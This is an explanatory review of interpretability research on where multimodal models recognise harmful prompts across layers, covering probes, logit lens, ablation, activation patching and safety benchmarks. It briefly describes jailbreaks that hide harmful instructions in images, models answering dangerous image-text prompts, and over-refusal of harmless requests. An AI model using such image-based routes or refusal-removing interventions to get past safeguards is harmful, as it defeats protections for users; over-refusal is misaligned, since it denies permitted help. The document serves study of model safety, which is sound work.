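# Where safety recognition and semantic understanding arise across the layers of multimodal language models, and why their order matters

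## How a vision-language model processes a prompt, layer by layer

A vision-language model combines a language model with an image encoder, so that it can process pictures and text in one sequence and reply in text. Suppose a user sends it the question "Should I drink all of this?" with a photograph of bleach. The question and the photograph are each harmless alone, but together they describe a danger. The model has to combine them, over a few dozen layers, before it can identify that danger. Does it classify a prompt as safe or unsafe at an earlier layer than the one where it has processed the prompt's full meaning? If so, does that order explain why it answers requests that it should refuse?

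The bleach prompt comes from *MSTS* (Röttger, Attanasio and colleagues, 2025), a test suite of 400 handwritten prompts whose unsafe meaning appears only when text and image are combined. Röttger and colleagues tested ten models on it in August 2024, and also tested two of them on text-only versions of every prompt. MiniCPM-2.6, an open-weight model, gave unsafe answers to 7.3% of the prompts with pictures and 2.5% of the text-only versions. For example, it answered yes to "Should I hang them?" beside a picture of a person, but no to the text-only version. (GPT-4o, a commercial model, was unsafe on 1.0% of both.) So MiniCPM-2.6 could often respond safely to a meaning expressed in words but fail when part of the same meaning was in a picture. The comparison doesn't show where inside the model the failure happened. *Self-Aware Safety Augmentation* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) attributes such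 failures to the order of the layers, with safety perception coming before understanding. Judging that claim requires knowing what a layer does.

### From picture to tokens

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector (a long list of numbers). A picture has no tokens, so a vision-language model has to create them from the image. *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (Zong, Bohdal and colleagues, 2024) describes the typical design as having three parts: a visual encoder already trained on images, a connector (which the paper calls a projection layer), and a language model already trained on text.

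The encoder turns the patches of the picture into feature vectors. These differ in length from the language model's token vectors, so the connector converts them. *MM-SafetyBench* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) lists the common ways of doing this. The simplest is a linear projection, a matrix multiplication that gives each visual vector the same length as a text token's vector. Another uses a fixed set of learned query vectors to extract the visual information relevant to the text, so every picture yields the same number of visual tokens. Either way, the photograph of the bleach becomes a series of vectors in the same sequence as the words of the question.

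The language model handles everything from there. It is a decoder, meaning it produces the reply one token at a time. For each token, the computation runs through all the layers from first to last and gives a probability for every possible next token, based on the image, the question and the reply so far.

### What a layer adds

Each decoder layer contains attention heads and an MLP block (a small feed-forward network). Attention heads move information between tokens. For a given token, a head assigns a weight to that token and to each earlier one, mixes their vectors according to those weights, and adds the result to the token's own vector. At the word "this" in the bleach prompt, for instance, a head might put most of its weight on the image tokens that cover the bottle, if they come earlier in the sequence. The MLP block transforms each token's vector separately. *Linking In-context Learning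 in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) describes attention heads as reading the current and all earlier positions, and MLP blocks as reading only the current one.

Both kinds of component add their output to what was there before. Write $h_i^{(l)}$ for the hidden state, the vector that the model holds for token $i$ after layer $l$. Then

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

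where $a_i^{(l)}$ is the combined output of the layer's attention heads and $m_i^{(l)}$ the output of its MLP block, which takes $h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)}$ as its input. Li, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, give the same update in other symbols. The version in Wang and colleagues' paper has only the attention term, which is worth remembering because they go on to look for safety in attention heads. Applying the update from the first layer to the last, layer $L$, gives

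$$h_i^{(L)} = h_i^{(0)} + \sum_{l=1}^{L}\left(a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}\right)$$

so the final vector is the token's starting vector plus everything that any layer has written at that position.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream and treat it as a channel through which layers communicate. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, while a single head often works with only 64 or 128, so two heads can write to parts of the stream that do not overlap. Because the contributions add up, layer 20 can directly read what layer 5 wrote. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) explains that any component can connect to any later one in this way.

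Information that a layer writes to the stream also stays there until a later layer removes it. To do so, a component has to read the information and add its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of components that do this, including MLP neurons whose output weights point almost opposite to their input weights. However, they reverse-engineered only toy models with one or two attention layers and no MLP blocks, so the hints about deletion are weak evidence for a model with 32 layers. The additive structure is part of the architecture, so it holds for large models too.

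The architecture allows later layers to correct what an earlier layer missed. Suppose that an early layer processes the words "Should I drink all of this?" as an ordinary question and writes no warning. Ten layers later, a head links "this" to the bleach. The next layer can still write a warning, and the reply depends on the sum of what all the layers write. An argument from the order of layers to a safety failure therefore also needs the premise that the later layers of the trained model do not make the correction, or that what they write has too little effect on the reply. An early site may also be only part of the mechanism. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that a model may encode refusal across many layers and components, so finding one internal direction that controls refusal does not rule out others.

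Still, the worry about order has some basis, because information in the stream moves only from earlier layers to later ones. A head in layer 5 cannot use anything that layer 20 computes in the same pass. If only components in the first few layers could trigger a refusal, they could not use an understanding formed at layer 20, at least for the first word of the reply. After that word, later layers can influence earlier ones through the output, because the model feeds the token it has just produced back into the first layer and layer 5 can read it on the next pass.

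### Why studies read the last token

A prompt with an image may fill hundreds of positions, each with its own hidden state at every layer. Most studies in this field look only at the last position before the reply begins.

Under causal attention, a token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it. If the image comes first, the vectors for the bleach bottle contain nothing about drinking at any layer, because the question comes after them. The last position can draw on both the image and the question. Li and colleagues argue that it therefore holds the most comprehensive information. Its vector at the final layer determines the first token of the reply, which is often where a refusal begins.

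Chat templates also make the last position convenient for experiments. Chat models wrap the user's text in a fixed template, which usually ends with a marker that opens the model's turn. The last token is then the same whether the prompt asks for a recipe or a weapon, and so is its starting vector $h^{(0)}$. If two prompts produce different vectors at this position in a later layer, the difference must have come from attention to the earlier tokens. Researchers can therefore compare the vectors layer by layer to find where they first differ.

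Measuring only the last token can make information seem to arise later than it does, because the information may exist elsewhere in the sequence for several layers before an attention head copies it to the last token. For example, the model might have linked "this" to the bleach by layer 10, at the position of the word "this", while the last token shows no trace of the link until layer 14. A layer number from a last-token study is therefore an upper bound on when the information first existed anywhere in the model. The delay may also differ between a crude signal of danger and the meaning of a whole scene.

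### Safety training, refusal and attack success

A language model that has only been pre-trained continues text and has no particular tendency to refuse requests. Developers add that tendency afterwards by fine-tuning the model on example conversations in which the right answer is a refusal, by training it on human preferences between pairs of answers, or by doing both. The model then replies to some requests with a phrase such as "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that." This training can also lead the model to refuse harmless requests. Li and colleagues cite "How to kill the process", a computing question that a safety-trained model may reject because of its wording.

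Developers usually build a vision-language model from a language model that has already been trained to refuse harmful requests. They connect an image encoder and train the combination on image captions and questions about images. Zong and colleagues found that this second round of training weakens refusal, even when prompts contain only text. They compared several vision-language models with the language models they were built on. On the unsafe questions in XSTest, which tests for both too little and too much refusal, Vicuna-7B failed to refuse 9.5%, while LLaVA-1.5-7B, which is built on it, failed to refuse 26.5%. Llama-2-7B-Chat refused all the plain harmful instructions in another test set, AdvBench, but MiniGPT-v2, which is built on it, failed to refuse 19%. Harmful material in the image-training data was part of the cause, but when the researchers removed what they could detect and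 retrained LLaVA, its failure rate on XSTest fell only to 22.5%.

None of these tests used an image, so at least some of these models' weakness has a source other than being late to work out what an image and a sentence mean together. Further safety training that includes images can repair some of the damage. *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?* (2024) applies both standard forms of this training, fine-tuning on example answers and training on preferences.

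A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a model answer a request it would normally refuse. Attack success rate, the share of harmful prompts that a model answers instead of refusing, is the usual measure of how well a jailbreak works and of how unsafe a model is in general. Papers compute it differently. In their main results, Zong and colleagues count an attack as successful when the reply contains none of a list of stock refusal phrases. Liu and colleagues count it as successful when the reply engages with the malicious question, and use GPT-4 to help decide. A reply that ignores the question and just describes the picture would count as a successful attack under the first rule but not the second.

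Liu and colleagues report that IDEFICS, an open model, stayed safe by producing irrelevant text, so they also measure a refusal rate, the share of replies that begin by declining. Röttger and colleagues call this kind of safety "safe by accident". On their 400 prompts, Qwen2-VL-7B gave unsafe answers to 7.3%, but another 53.0% of its answers were safe only because the model misread the prompt, asked for clarification or otherwise missed the danger. Such accidentally safe answers averaged 28.5% across the seven open models. Röttger and colleagues think it very plausible that the same models would give more unsafe answers if they were more capable. The link between late understanding and unsafe answers is therefore not simple, since a model that never understands the prompt will often do no harm.

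### The test sets that recur

Three sets supply many of the harmful prompts in the studies that follow.

- MM-SafetyBench, from Liu and colleagues, has 1,680 unsafe questions in 13 scenarios. Each comes with three pictures (a generated image, a picture of the key phrase in print, and the two combined), which makes 5,040 pairs.
- FigStep renders harmful instructions as pictures of text.
- VLGuard, from Zong and colleagues, has 2,000 images for training and 1,000 for testing. The test pairs consist of safe images with safe instructions, safe images with harmful instructions, and harmful images.

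Averages over MM-SafetyBench can mislead because attack success rates vary widely between scenarios. With no image, LLaVA-1.5-7B has an average rate of 41%, but the rate is 3% to 26% in eight scenarios and 79% to 95% in the other five. Those five concern political topics or legal, financial and health advice, where a reply can count as unsafe merely because it gives an opinion or lacks a disclaimer. The effect of images is much clearer within a single scenario. For illegal activity, the rate rises from about 5% with text alone to 79% when the key phrase appears as printed words in an image.

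The sets also differ in where the harm appears. Röttger and colleagues criticize most earlier tests, including MM-SafetyBench, for using text that is unsafe by itself. That criticism fits MM-SafetyBench's pilot experiment, which paired openly harmful questions with pictures, better than the finished set, where the question refers to the picture and the key phrase appears only in the picture. Even so, a picture that prints or shows something dangerous can reveal the harm without the text, and in FigStep the picture contains the whole instruction. The bleach prompt is harder because its text and image are each safe and only their combined meaning is unsafe. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) treats such cases as a separate class and tests them with a set named SIUO. Wang and colleagues took the harmful examples for their study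 of semantic understanding from MM-SafetyBench, FigStep and VLGuard, so a model could tell many of those examples from harmless ones without combining text and image.

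## What it means for a capacity to be present at a layer, and how it is measured

A claim that a model recognises harm at layer 10 can mean four different things: a classifier can decode harmfulness from the hidden states at that layer; the hidden states for harmful and harmless prompts point in clearly different directions; the hidden state is already close to the words of a refusal, such as "sorry"; or the model uses what layer 10 contributes, so that removing it changes the reply. A claim that the model understands a prompt at layer 15 is ambiguous in the same way. Each meaning is tested with different methods, which can identify different layers even for the same capacity in the same model.

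### Decodable: what a classifier can tell from a hidden state

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on hidden states. To test for harmfulness at layer $l$, they run the model on labelled prompts, record the last token's hidden state $h^{(l)}$ for each, and fit a weight vector $w_l$ and an offset $b_l$ so that

$$P(\text{harmful}) = \sigma\left(w_l^\top h^{(l)} + b_l\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

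is close to 1 for harmful prompts and close to 0 for harmless ones. They then apply the probe to prompts that they left out of the training and count how many it classifies correctly. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, guessing scores 0.50. Training a new probe for every layer gives a curve of accuracy against depth.

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced linear probes and found that classes became steadily easier to separate with depth. But they studied image classifiers, whose last layer has to separate the classes linearly. A language model doesn't have to separate harmful from harmless inputs this way, so a property that is decodable at one layer may not be decodable at later ones. For example, *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes how Bürger and colleagues trained probes to tell true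 statements from false ones. The probes worked in the early to middle layers, but in later layers the information either disappeared or was no longer linearly separable.

The classifier is restricted to a linear one because a more powerful classifier might work out the answer itself from simpler information in the hidden state, and its accuracy would then be weak evidence of what the model had computed. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) gives this reason, and adds that non-linear probes raised accuracy without changing its conclusions. The choice of classifier can greatly change the onset layer, however. In *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained a linear classifier and a small neural network to sort prompts into normal, malicious and jailbreak. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the linear classifier scored 75.8%, 85.6%, 91.1%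 and 99.6% after the first four layers, numbered 0 to 3, while the small network scored 98.7% after layer 0. With a threshold of 95%, the onset is therefore layer 3 for the linear classifier and layer 0 for the small network.

Neither result shows whether the model uses the information. *What do your logits know?* (2026) calls this the distinction between availability and causal use, and treats the distinction as well established.

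### Separated: how far apart the states are

Instead of training a classifier, researchers can measure the angle between hidden states. For two vectors $u$ and $v$,

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}, \qquad \angle(u,v) = \arccos\left(\cos(u,v)\right).$$

Any two prompts differ somewhat, so the angle between a harmful and a harmless prompt means little without a baseline. Li and colleagues subtract the angle between two harmless prompts. Writing $n$ and $n'$ for harmless prompts and $m$ for a malicious one, the gap at layer $l$ is

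$$\text{gap}(l) = \text{average of } \left[\angle\left(h^{(l)}_n, h^{(l)}_m\right) - \angle\left(h^{(l)}_n, h^{(l)}_{n'}\right)\right].$$

For Phi-3-mini, one of the four models they compared, they drew 500 random pairs of each type from 100 harmless and 100 malicious prompts. They prefer angles to cosines because the same change in angle can change the cosine by very different amounts. Going from 0 to 10 degrees lowers the cosine by 0.015, while going from 40 to 50 degrees lowers it by 0.123.

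A probe can classify prompts perfectly at a layer with almost no angular gap. Suppose every hidden state has a length of about 100, and harmful prompts differ from harmless ones only in one dimension, where they have +1 instead of −1. The gap is then at most about one degree, but a probe that uses only that dimension classifies every prompt correctly. So the lack of a clear gap doesn't show that a layer fails to recognize malicious content, although Li and colleagues interpret their results for the first few layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct this way. Zhou and colleagues' linear classifier reached 99.6% accuracy by layer 3 of the same model, though on different prompts. Li and colleagues themselves consider the gap too imprecise to locate safety layers, since it reduces a whole vector to one number and then averages over many pairs.

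Researchers often illustrate separation with t-SNE plots, which draw each hidden state as a point on a plane. The algorithm converts distances between the original vectors into neighbour probabilities $p_{ij}$, does the same for the points on the plane to get $q_{ij}$, and moves the points to minimize $\sum_{i,j} p_{ij}\log(p_{ij}/q_{ij})$. The plots are useful for exploring data. Proofs guarantee that t-SNE can display the vectors' clusters if they are compact and well separated.

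Clear clusters in a t-SNE plot do not establish that the underlying data is well clustered. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) measures separation with the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and compares a point's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other cluster. The paper proves that any well-clustered plot could also have come from data with a silhouette score arbitrarily close to zero, because adding the same constant to every squared distance makes the clusters relatively less distinct but leaves the plot unchanged. It also proves that two almost identical datasets can give completely different plots, and shows that adding a single point can destroy a plot's clusters. *T-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data* (2021) documents the opposite error, in which t-SNE fails to display real clusters.

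Suppose a paper's plots show one mixed cluster at layer 9 and two separate clusters at layer 10. The separation may have grown a lot between the two layers, or hardly at all. The plots can't establish an onset layer because they give no measured quantity to compare with a threshold. Computing the silhouette score or the angular gap on the original vectors would at least provide that quantity.

### Expressed: which words a state is closest to

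At the end of the network, the model multiplies its final hidden state by a vocabulary matrix $W_U$ to get a score, or logit, for every token it could produce next. The logit lens applies the same step early:

$$\text{LogitLens}\left(h^{(l)}\right) = \text{LayerNorm}\left[h^{(l)}\right] W_U,$$

where LayerNorm is the model's usual rescaling of the vector. This is equivalent to letting all the later layers write nothing. If the highest-scoring tokens at layer 20 are "sorry" and "cannot", the state at layer 20 already points towards a refusal. One way to turn this into a number is to build a vector $r$ that has a 1 for each of a list of refusal words and a 0 for every other token, and take $\cos(\text{LogitLens}(h^{(l)}), r)$. The values are small because the vectors have an entry for each of tens of thousands of tokens.

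The logit lens is least reliable in the early layers. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that for two models, BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top token in more than half the layers was often just the input token. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens put too much probability on some tokens and too little on others, a bias of 4 to 5 bits at most layers. (For comparison, the final outputs of the smallest and largest Pythia models that they compared differ by 0.0068 bits.) Part of the cause is that a model may represent the same feature differently at different depths, and $W_U$ fits only the last format. Belrose and colleagues therefore train a matrix $A_l$ and an offset $b_l$ for each layer, which convert its states into that format:

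$$\text{TunedLens}_l\left(h^{(l)}\right) = \text{LogitLens}\left(A_l h^{(l)} + b_l\right).$$

On one passage, the logit lens gave nothing interpretable for GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21 of 32 (66% of the depth), while the tuned lens did give interpretable output before that layer.

If the logit lens shows no refusal words at an early layer, that is weak evidence that the layer has no information about harm. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models choose a script to write in, uses the logit lens only on the last ten layers for this reason, and treats the results as decodable information rather than causal evidence. Measuring one capacity with a probe and another with the logit lens will tend to place the probed one at an earlier layer, regardless of which arises first in the model.

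### Used: what changes when researchers intervene

Decoding, measuring angles and scoring words all leave the model unchanged. To find out whether a component affects the reply, researchers have to change that component and see whether the reply changes.

**Ablation** removes a component $c$, such as an attention head. Researchers can replace its output with zeros, with its average over a dataset, or with its output on an unrelated prompt. For safety, a natural measure of the effect is the rise in attack success rate (ASR):

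$$\Delta_c = \text{ASR}(\text{model without } c) - \text{ASR}(\text{intact model}).$$

Researchers can also ablate a direction instead of a whole component. If $\hat{w}$ is a probe's weight vector scaled to length 1, then $h' = h - (h\cdot\hat{w})\,\hat{w}$ removes the part of the hidden state that the probe depends on. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, shows that the property usually remains in the hidden state after this ablation. Jiang trained small models on formal tasks such as tracking how deeply brackets nest, ablated the probe's direction, and fitted a fresh probe to what remained. In every case checked, the fresh probe recovered the original accuracy. A model may store the same fact in two dimensions, so deleting one leaves the other readable. The damage to the task then depends on which copy the later layers use.

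Jiang's remedy is to keep removing directions until no linear probe beats chance, and to compare the damage with that from removing equally many random directions. On a parity task (is the number of ones odd or even?), two small pretrained models lost 71% and 89% of their above-chance accuracy, compared with less than 3% for random directions, even though the removal was incomplete. Ablating the single direction had suggested that the models hardly used the information.

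**Parameter scaling** strengthens or weakens layers instead of removing them. Li and colleagues multiply the weights of a range of layers by a factor near 1 and measure how the model's refusals change. Counting refusals of harmful prompts was too coarse to distinguish between similar ranges. Scaling either layers 6 to 12 or layers 7 to 12 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct by 1.2 cut the number of malicious prompts it was inclined to answer from 29 to 9. So they counted how many of 721 harmless prompts with dangerous-sounding verbs the model wrongly refused.

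Llama-2-7B-Chat refused 169 of these harmless prompts before any scaling. With a factor of 1.15, scaling layers 9 to 12 raised the count to 187 and layers 9 to 14 raised it to 237, but layers 9 to 15 gave only 218, so the upper limit was set at layer 14. Moving the lower limit down then gave a peak of 297 refusals for layers 6 to 14, and only 189 for layers 5 to 14. By this criterion, the model's safety layers are 6 to 14 of 32 (19% to 44% of the depth). Because every prompt was harmless, the criterion tracks how readily the model refuses rather than how well it recognises harm.

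**Activation patching** copies a hidden state from one run into another. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, used two questions that differ in one word, asking how to make a bomb or how to make a cake. They ran Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on the bomb question and saved its hidden states. Then they ran it on the cake question, overwrote the states at one token position across three consecutive layers with the saved ones, and checked whether the model now declined to explain the cake. In symbols, they asked how

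$$P\left(\text{refusal} \mid x_{\text{cake}},\ h_i^{(l)} \leftarrow h_i^{(l)}(x_{\text{bomb}})\right)$$

compares with the ordinary chance of refusal on $x_{\text{cake}}$, for each position $i$ and starting layer $l$. Measuring only the likelihood of "I'm sorry" would have misled them, because some patches merely made the model begin with "I'm" and go on to "happy", so they also looked for full refusals.

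Patching a state from a harmful run into a harmless run tests whether that state is sufficient to cause a refusal, and the reverse patch tests whether the state it replaces is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that neither result implies the other. They also point out that a component patched at a late layer already reflects all the earlier layers of the run it came from. A successful patch at layer 20 may therefore carry information about harm that the model computed at layer 5.

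Early successes need care too. Patching at the word "bomb" had an effect from the shallow layers on, but this amounts to little more than changing the word in the question. The question mark that follows is more informative. Patches there did almost nothing in the shallow layers and had their strongest effect in the intermediate ones. Over 40 pairs of prompts, Hu and colleagues also found that the effective layers became deeper as the position moved further from the harmful word, so a layer number from patching only makes sense together with a token position. (Back-patching, a variant, copies a state from a later layer into an earlier one.)

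**Steering** adds a direction to the hidden state, $h' = h + \alpha d$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. The direction $d$ might be the average state on harmful prompts minus the average on harmless ones, or it might be a probe's weight vector. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) describes this link between probing and intervention. If steering makes a model refuse a question about cakes, the direction can cause a refusal. But it may do so at a strength that never occurs in ordinary use, so the refusal does not prove that the model normally relies on that direction at that layer. Hu and colleagues object that steering studies typically choose the critical layers only after deriving the direction, which can hide where the causal components are.

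### Why removing a component may change nothing

Suppose that two attention heads can each trigger a refusal alone. Ablating either one doesn't raise attack success, because the other still triggers the refusal, so ablating heads one at a time will make it seem that neither matters. Heimersheim and Nanda call this an OR gate, and recommend patching the state from a run with the behaviour into a run without it, because either head will then produce the behaviour. In an AND gate, a refusal needs both heads, so ablating either one removes the refusal, but patching either one alone into a harmless run has no effect. *PatchLens* (2026) gives the standard interpretation of a patch with no effect, that the relevant information was elsewhere, but this would be wrong for an AND gate.

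Language models do have backups of this sort. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied how a 7-billion-parameter model recalls facts. It measured each layer's importance by its direct contribution to the answer and by how much the answer suffered when the layer was ablated. Ablation should do at least as much damage as losing the direct contribution, since it may also disrupt later layers, but for most prompts and layers it did less. When attention layer 18 was ablated, for instance, attention layer 20 contributed more. Heimersheim and Nanda cite this work for the figure that backup restores about 70% of the lost effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) shows how to calculate the size of a repair, using the example of a head that directly contributes 0.5 to the correct token's score. Ablating the head lowers the score by only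 0.2, so the rest of the model has made up 0.3.

It may be wrong to think of the later components as stepping in. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that many of them were pushing against the main signal all along, and that ablation just gives them less to push against. They asked four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters to judge statements true or false, and varied the strength $\lambda$ of the main true-or-false signal, from 1 (intact) through 0 (removed) to −1 (swapped for its opposite). Within that range, the contribution of a later component $r$ to the correct verdict was close to a straight line:

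$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda.$$

A negative $\gamma_r$ means that the component's contribution rises as the main signal weakens. Of the 81 later components tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. On this account, replacing a component with zeros or an average sets $\lambda$ to a value that the experimenter hasn't chosen and that varies from prompt to prompt. The experiment covered only factual verdicts, so refusals may not work the same way, but the result is a reason to distrust small ablation effects in general.

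Attack success rate makes the problem worse because it measures only whether the model refuses. If an ablation halves a refusal signal that was three times as strong as necessary, the model still refuses and the rate doesn't change.

### One capacity, four onset layers

The onset layer is the first layer at which a chosen measure passes a stated threshold. The following example uses made-up numbers for one capacity (recognising harmful prompts) in a four-layer model.

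| Measure (invented values) | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Threshold | Onset layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 2 |
| Angular gap, degrees | 0 | 2 | 15 | 16 | 10 | 3 |
| Refusal-word cosine | 0 | 0 | 0.005 | 0.020 | 0.010 | 4 |
| Rise in attack success after ablation, points | 0 | 40 | 5 | 1 | 20 | 2 |

All four rows could describe the same process. Layer 2 writes a small signal that marks the prompt as harmful. A probe can detect this signal at once, but the signal barely turns the vector. Layer 3 amplifies it, which opens the angular gap, and layer 4 converts it into words. Ablating layer 2 does the most damage because it removes the signal at its source. Ablation effects fall again after layer 2 because they measure what each layer adds, while the other three measures depend on everything written up to that layer.

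Measuring two capacities with different methods can make one appear to arise before the other. Suppose one study uses a probe and finds that harmfulness recognition begins at layer 2, and another uses the angular gap and finds that semantic understanding begins at layer 3. Measured by the angular gap, harmfulness recognition also begins at layer 3, so the apparent order may come entirely from the choice of method. The choice of threshold can have the same effect. In the same model, raising the probe's threshold from 0.90 to 0.96 moves the onset of harmfulness recognition from layer 2 to layer 3.

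We can tell which of two capacities arises first only if we measure both in the same sense, on the same model and the same prompts. Even then, the order may reflect which property is easier to compute. When Jiang's four-layer transformers were trained to track bracket depth, the answer was perfectly decodable from the first layer, because depth is just the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing ones. When they were trained on parity, decoding accuracy rose gradually and peaked only at the last layer. Harmfulness could be as easy to compute as bracket depth if a few words in the prompts reveal it, and much harder if they don't.

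The way layers are numbered and states are returned can also shift the reported onset by a layer. Zhou and colleagues call the first layer 0, so their layer 3 is the fourth. Jiang warns that some software returns the state before a layer's update where a researcher might expect the state after it, and that the last state returned may be normalized instead of raw.

### The controls a sound study needs

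The most important control is matched prompts. If the harmful prompts come from a collection of attacks and the harmless ones from a trivia quiz, a probe can separate them by length, tone or topic. Hu and colleagues' pairs differ in a single word, which removes most of these cues. Every state before that word is identical in the two runs, so patching those states should do nothing, and this can be used to check the experiment.

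Matching is harder when the danger lies in a combination, as in the bleach prompt. If the hidden state has one direction for "bleach" and another for "drinking", a linear probe can add the two and flag prompts that contain both, even if the model has never combined them. A stricter set would pair each picture with each question. Drinking bleach is dangerous and drinking fresh milk is not, but after a month in a warm cupboard, milk is risky to use and bleach is fine. Neither the picture alone, the question alone, nor any weighted sum of the two would predict the label, so high accuracy from a linear probe would be good evidence that the model had combined them.

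Shuffled labels give a baseline for the probe itself. Researchers assign the labels at random, train the probe again and see how well it does. Barez and colleagues give the formula for the difference, known as selectivity:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real labels} - \text{accuracy on control labels}.$$

Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced control tasks in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They gave each word a fixed random label, so that a probe could succeed only by learning the assignment. When they probed for parts of speech, linear probes were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that such a task rewards pure memorisation and looks nothing like natural language. A more targeted control shuffles labels only within groups that share a suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought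 Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tests whether its probes relied on a state's position in the text by shuffling labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in its main results still beat the shuffled controls. A study of harmfulness could similarly shuffle labels within each topic.

Zhou and colleagues' classifiers do no better than chance on the embedding layer, before any processing, and they take this as proof that the classifiers can't overfit. But a fixed chat template gives the last token the same starting vector for every prompt, so even a classifier prone to overfitting couldn't tell the prompts apart there. Their use of held-out test prompts is better protection against overfitting.

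Ablation needs a random baseline, because removing enough of anything damages a model. In one of Jiang's transformers with hidden states of 128 dimensions, deleting 32 directions chosen by probes reduced above-chance accuracy by 83%, while deleting 32 random ones reduced it by 4%. Deleting 100 random directions reduced it by 59%, which made the comparison much less informative. For attention heads, the equivalent baseline is to remove the same number of random heads from the same layers. In activation patching, the choice of metric and replacement prompt can change which parts of a model seem important, as Zhang and Nanda (2023) found in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*. A sample audit procedure in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) includes repeating the analysis with other metrics, random seeds and prompts.

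Finally, a probe should be tested on data from a source it wasn't trained on. Held-out prompts from the same collection share its quirks, so they can't show whether the probe has learned those quirks instead of harmfulness. The harmfulness probes in *False Sense of Security* (2025) did far worse on new datasets. It also helps to compare the probe with a classifier that uses only word counts. If the two score the same, the probe's accuracy is no evidence that the model represents more than the request's vocabulary. *Structured but Silent* (2026) probed Llama 3.1 8B for the capabilities that a request calls for, and tested the probes on 220 requests with deliberately misleading wording. The probes beat the word-count classifier by 12 to 23 percentage points, depending on the property.

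## How early text models tell harmful prompts from harmless ones

Two studies from 2024 seem to disagree about how early text models distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. Zhou and colleagues found that simple classifiers can tell them apart after only a few layers, even in base models, which have had no safety training. Li and colleagues found no difference between the two kinds of prompt in the first layers, and none at any layer of a base model. Both studies used text-only models, but their results still matter for vision-language models because LLaVA-1.5-7B uses Vicuna-7B, which Zhou and colleagues tested, as its language model.

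### Two measures, two answers about base models

Zhou and colleagues tested models with 7 to 70 billion parameters from five families (Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral, Vicuna and Falcon). They took harmful questions from three published collections and had GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus write harmless ones. On held-out prompts, their classifiers' accuracy rose from near chance at the embedding to almost 80% after the first layer, and passed 95% within a few more layers. Results were about the same for base and chat models. Zhou and colleagues conclude that models learn ethical concepts during pre-training, and that safety training only links those concepts to refusal.

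The exact layer varies with the model. In the test with jailbreak prompts as a third class, the linear classifier passed 95% accuracy at layer 2 of 32 in Llama-2-7B-Chat (6% of the depth), layer 3 of 32 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct (9%), and layer 5 of 80 in Llama-3-70B-Instruct (6%). The largest model therefore needed the most layers, but not the largest share of its depth.

Li and colleagues measured the angular gap, which is how much further apart a harmful and a harmless prompt are than two harmless ones. In all four of their safety-trained models, the gap was close to zero in the first layers, widened in the middle and then levelled off. The base versions of Llama-2, Llama-3 and Gemma showed no noticeable gap at any layer, and the fourth model, Phi-3, has no public base version. They conclude that base models can't tell the two kinds of prompt apart, and that safety training creates the layers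 that can.

They reject the objection that the gap merely reflects different distributions of harmful and harmless states, because such a difference should produce a gap from the first layer on, and in base models too. But a probe can find differences far too small to show up as an angle.

A simplified model shows how large the discrepancy can be. Suppose that harmless states vary randomly around an average, and that harmful states vary in the same way but are shifted by a vector $\delta$ at right angles to that average. Let $R$ be the typical length of a harmless state and $s$ the amount of random variation along $\delta$. Then

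$$\text{probe accuracy} \approx \Phi\left(\frac{\|\delta\|}{2s}\right), \qquad \frac{\cos(\text{harmless, harmful})}{\cos(\text{harmless, harmless})} \approx \frac{R}{\sqrt{R^2+\|\delta\|^2}},$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The probe's accuracy depends on how the shift compares with the variation in one direction. The angle depends on how the shift compares with the length of the whole vector, which is usually much greater.

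This example uses invented values of $R = 100$ and $s = 1$, with a typical angle of 26 degrees between two harmless prompts. A shift of 5 lets a linear probe classify 99.4% of prompts correctly but opens a gap of only 0.15 degrees, too small to notice on a plot. If safety training then increases the shift to 50, probe accuracy rises to nearly 100% and the gap grows to about 10.5 degrees. Someone who measured only angles would conclude that safety training had created the distinction, even though the probe could already detect it. Probe accuracy alone would barely reflect the tenfold increase in the shift.

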